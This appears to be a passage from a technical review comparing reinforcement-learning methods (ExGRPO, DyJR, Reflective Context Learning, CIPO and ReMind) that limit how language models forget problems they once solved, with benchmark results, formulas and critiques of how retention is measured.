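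Unlike the other method, ExGRPO is meant to help the model learn more from answers it has already produced, and the model can learn little more from a problem it has fully solved. Half of each batch consists of replayed problems. For each one, the method takes the stored answer that the current model is least uncertain about and compares it with seven new answers. On six mathematics benchmarks, ExGRPO raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 45.3% to 48.3%. When replay made up three-quarters of the batch, the model did worse than with no replay.

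ExGRPO also favours problems that the model solves about half the time, but only weakly if the published formula is taken literally. A problem solved once in eight attempts gets 93% of the weight of one solved four times in eight. ExGRPO therefore selects problems mostly by retiring solved ones and leaving out those the model has never solved.

Zhan and colleagues did not report how many retired problems the model could still solve at the end of training. By then, the retired set was about as large as the replay buffer, so forgetting those problems could matter. When Qin and colleagues ran ExGRPO in image-and-text experiments, it averaged 61.16%, between GRPO and ReMind.

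Another rule removes answers by age. *DyJR* (2026) keeps correct answers for only eight training steps and uses them to stop the model from abandoning recent ways of solving a problem. With its usual rule for choosing answers, keeping them for 16, 32 or 64 steps lowered the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.1% to 32.9%, 31.7% and 30.9%, respectively. Old answers can keep a model using outdated methods. ReMind avoids this by storing the question and asking for new answers.

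Forgetting can happen even when training doesn't change the model's weights. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) improves an AI agent by editing its *playbook*, a set of written instructions that the agent reads before each task. After a failure, a second language model diagnoses the cause and changes the playbook. An edit that fixes one task can overwrite advice that another task needs.

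Their replay buffer stores failed tasks, which supply half of each batch when enough are available. A task leaves after a set number of consecutive passes or a set number of consecutive failures. The passes come from different rounds of editing, so they test whether a fix survives later changes, which ReMind's eight simultaneous answers can't do. The failure limit keeps impossible tasks from taking up too much of the practice. ReMind needs such a limit less because it stores only problems the model has solved. But the buffer may drop a difficult task just before the playbook becomes good enough to solve it.

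Vassilyev and colleagues tested the buffer with two agents on four sets of tasks. Removing it from the full method lowered the score in six of the eight combinations and slightly raised it in the other two. The largest drop was from 51.3% to 33.3%, on a web research benchmark.

Under the full method, the agent solved each of the 57 individually tracked tasks at some point during training, but never more than 91.2% of them with any one version of the playbook. On average, it was failing 12.8% of the tasks despite having solved them within the last five rounds. It later recovered from 93% of its lapses. Some of these changes were probably due to chance.

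### Learning to correct an attempt without spoiling it

Ren and colleagues reuse the model's attempts differently in *correction-oriented policy optimization* (CIPO). The method adds one of the model's recent answers to the original problem, tells the model that the answer may or may not be correct, and asks for a new solution. Training combines these corrections with ordinary attempts. A nearly correct answer is easier to repair than a badly wrong one, so corrections can distinguish between failures that ordinary GRPO would penalise equally.

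If the model sees only failed attempts, it may learn to change every answer, including correct ones. CIPO therefore mixes in successful attempts and adjusts their share, ρ, after each step:

ρ_new = ρ · [1 + 0.8(0.8 − R) + 0.3 · max(0, R_prev − R) + 0.05 · min(c, 3)]

R is the model's average reward when it starts from a successful attempt, R_prev is the same average one step earlier, and c counts how many steps in a row R has been below its target of 0.8. The share ρ starts at 0.3 and stays between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose R falls from 0.7 to 0.6, so c is now 2. The bracket is 1 + 0.16 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 1.29, and ρ rises from 0.30 to about 0.39. Failed attempts then make up 61% of the mixture instead of 70%.

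CIPO also gives a reward of −1 instead of 0 when the model starts from a correct answer and produces a wrong one. Removing this penalty had the largest effect of any change Ren and colleagues tested. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 64.38% to 57.41%, below the 59.83% that GRPO scored alone. The score was 60.19% with a fixed, equal mixture of successful and failed attempts.

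The researchers' formulas suggest an explanation other than their conclusion that the penalty directly discourages the model from spoiling correct answers. All the answers in a correction group start from the same attempt, so the penalty applies to every wrong answer in the group or to none. If six of eight answers are correct and each earns a reward of 1, the advantages are +0.58 for correct answers and −1.73 for wrong ones, whether the wrong answers get 0 or −1, because the formula subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.

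Unless the training code groups answers differently, the penalty can act only through ρ. With the penalty, 90% rather than 80% of the new answers must be correct for R to reach 0.8. CIPO therefore keeps more successful attempts in the mixture, which may be what protects the model.

CIPO uses attempts from the latest training steps and has no long-term store. It penalizes the model for turning a correct answer it has just seen into a wrong one, whereas ReMind addresses problems that the model becomes unable to solve over many updates. Ren and colleagues did not test whether CIPO also reduces this kind of forgetting.

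### Whether better scores mean better retention

Benchmarks consist mostly of new problems, so a higher score doesn't show that a model has kept its old solutions. The reviews could also have taught it something useful for other problems. Qin and colleagues tried two simpler kinds of review, each taking the same 2% of training. Reviewing random prompts from everything the model had seen raised the GRPO average from 60.25% to 62.92%, and reviewing random mastered prompts raised it to 62.40%. The first method therefore achieved about 70% of ReMind's gain without tracking which problems the model had mastered.

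The researchers also counted the validation problems that the model had once solved but now got wrong. ReMind reduced this number from about 190 to 155, while the number of problems the model had ever solved was about 500 with or without it. The losses equal the problems ever solved minus those solved now. If two models have ever solved equally many problems, the one with fewer losses must therefore be more accurate, so the drop in losses and the gain in accuracy are the same finding. The counts suggest that ReMind's advantage came from solving problems more consistently, since it didn't solve a wider range of them.

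Chance also inflates this count. A problem that the model solves half the time soon counts as "once solved" and then appears lost in about half of later tests. Repeated testing alone could explain part of the steady rise under GRPO.

A later check looked at training prompts that had passed a review by step 200, with 16 answers to each. The model trained with ReMind got at least one answer wrong on 11.5% of the prompts, compared with 15.3% for the GRPO model. This favours ReMind, but the comparison is uneven because the ReMind model had mastered these prompts, while the GRPO model may never have mastered some of them. Its failures on those would not be forgetting. The test is also very strict, since one wrong answer in 16 counts as a failure. If every prompt had the same success rate, the ReMind model would be answering correctly about 99.2% of the time and the GRPO model about 99.0%.

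Qin and colleagues also tried returning prompts to the queue after they had passed, within the same 2% limit. The average benchmark score was 63.78%, slightly below the usual 64.06%. They did not measure retention in this version, so it may have preserved more old solutions without improving the score.

The most reliable comparison used 64 answers to each of 700 validation problems, which greatly reduces the effect of luck. Before training, the model solved 292 of these problems at least once, but in no more than half of its attempts. It could no longer solve 11.0% of the 292 after GRPO training, compared with 6.8% after training with ReMind. The difference is 12 problems, from one run of each method. The comparison covers only problems that the model could solve before training, so it doesn't show how many problems the model learned to solve during training and then lost.
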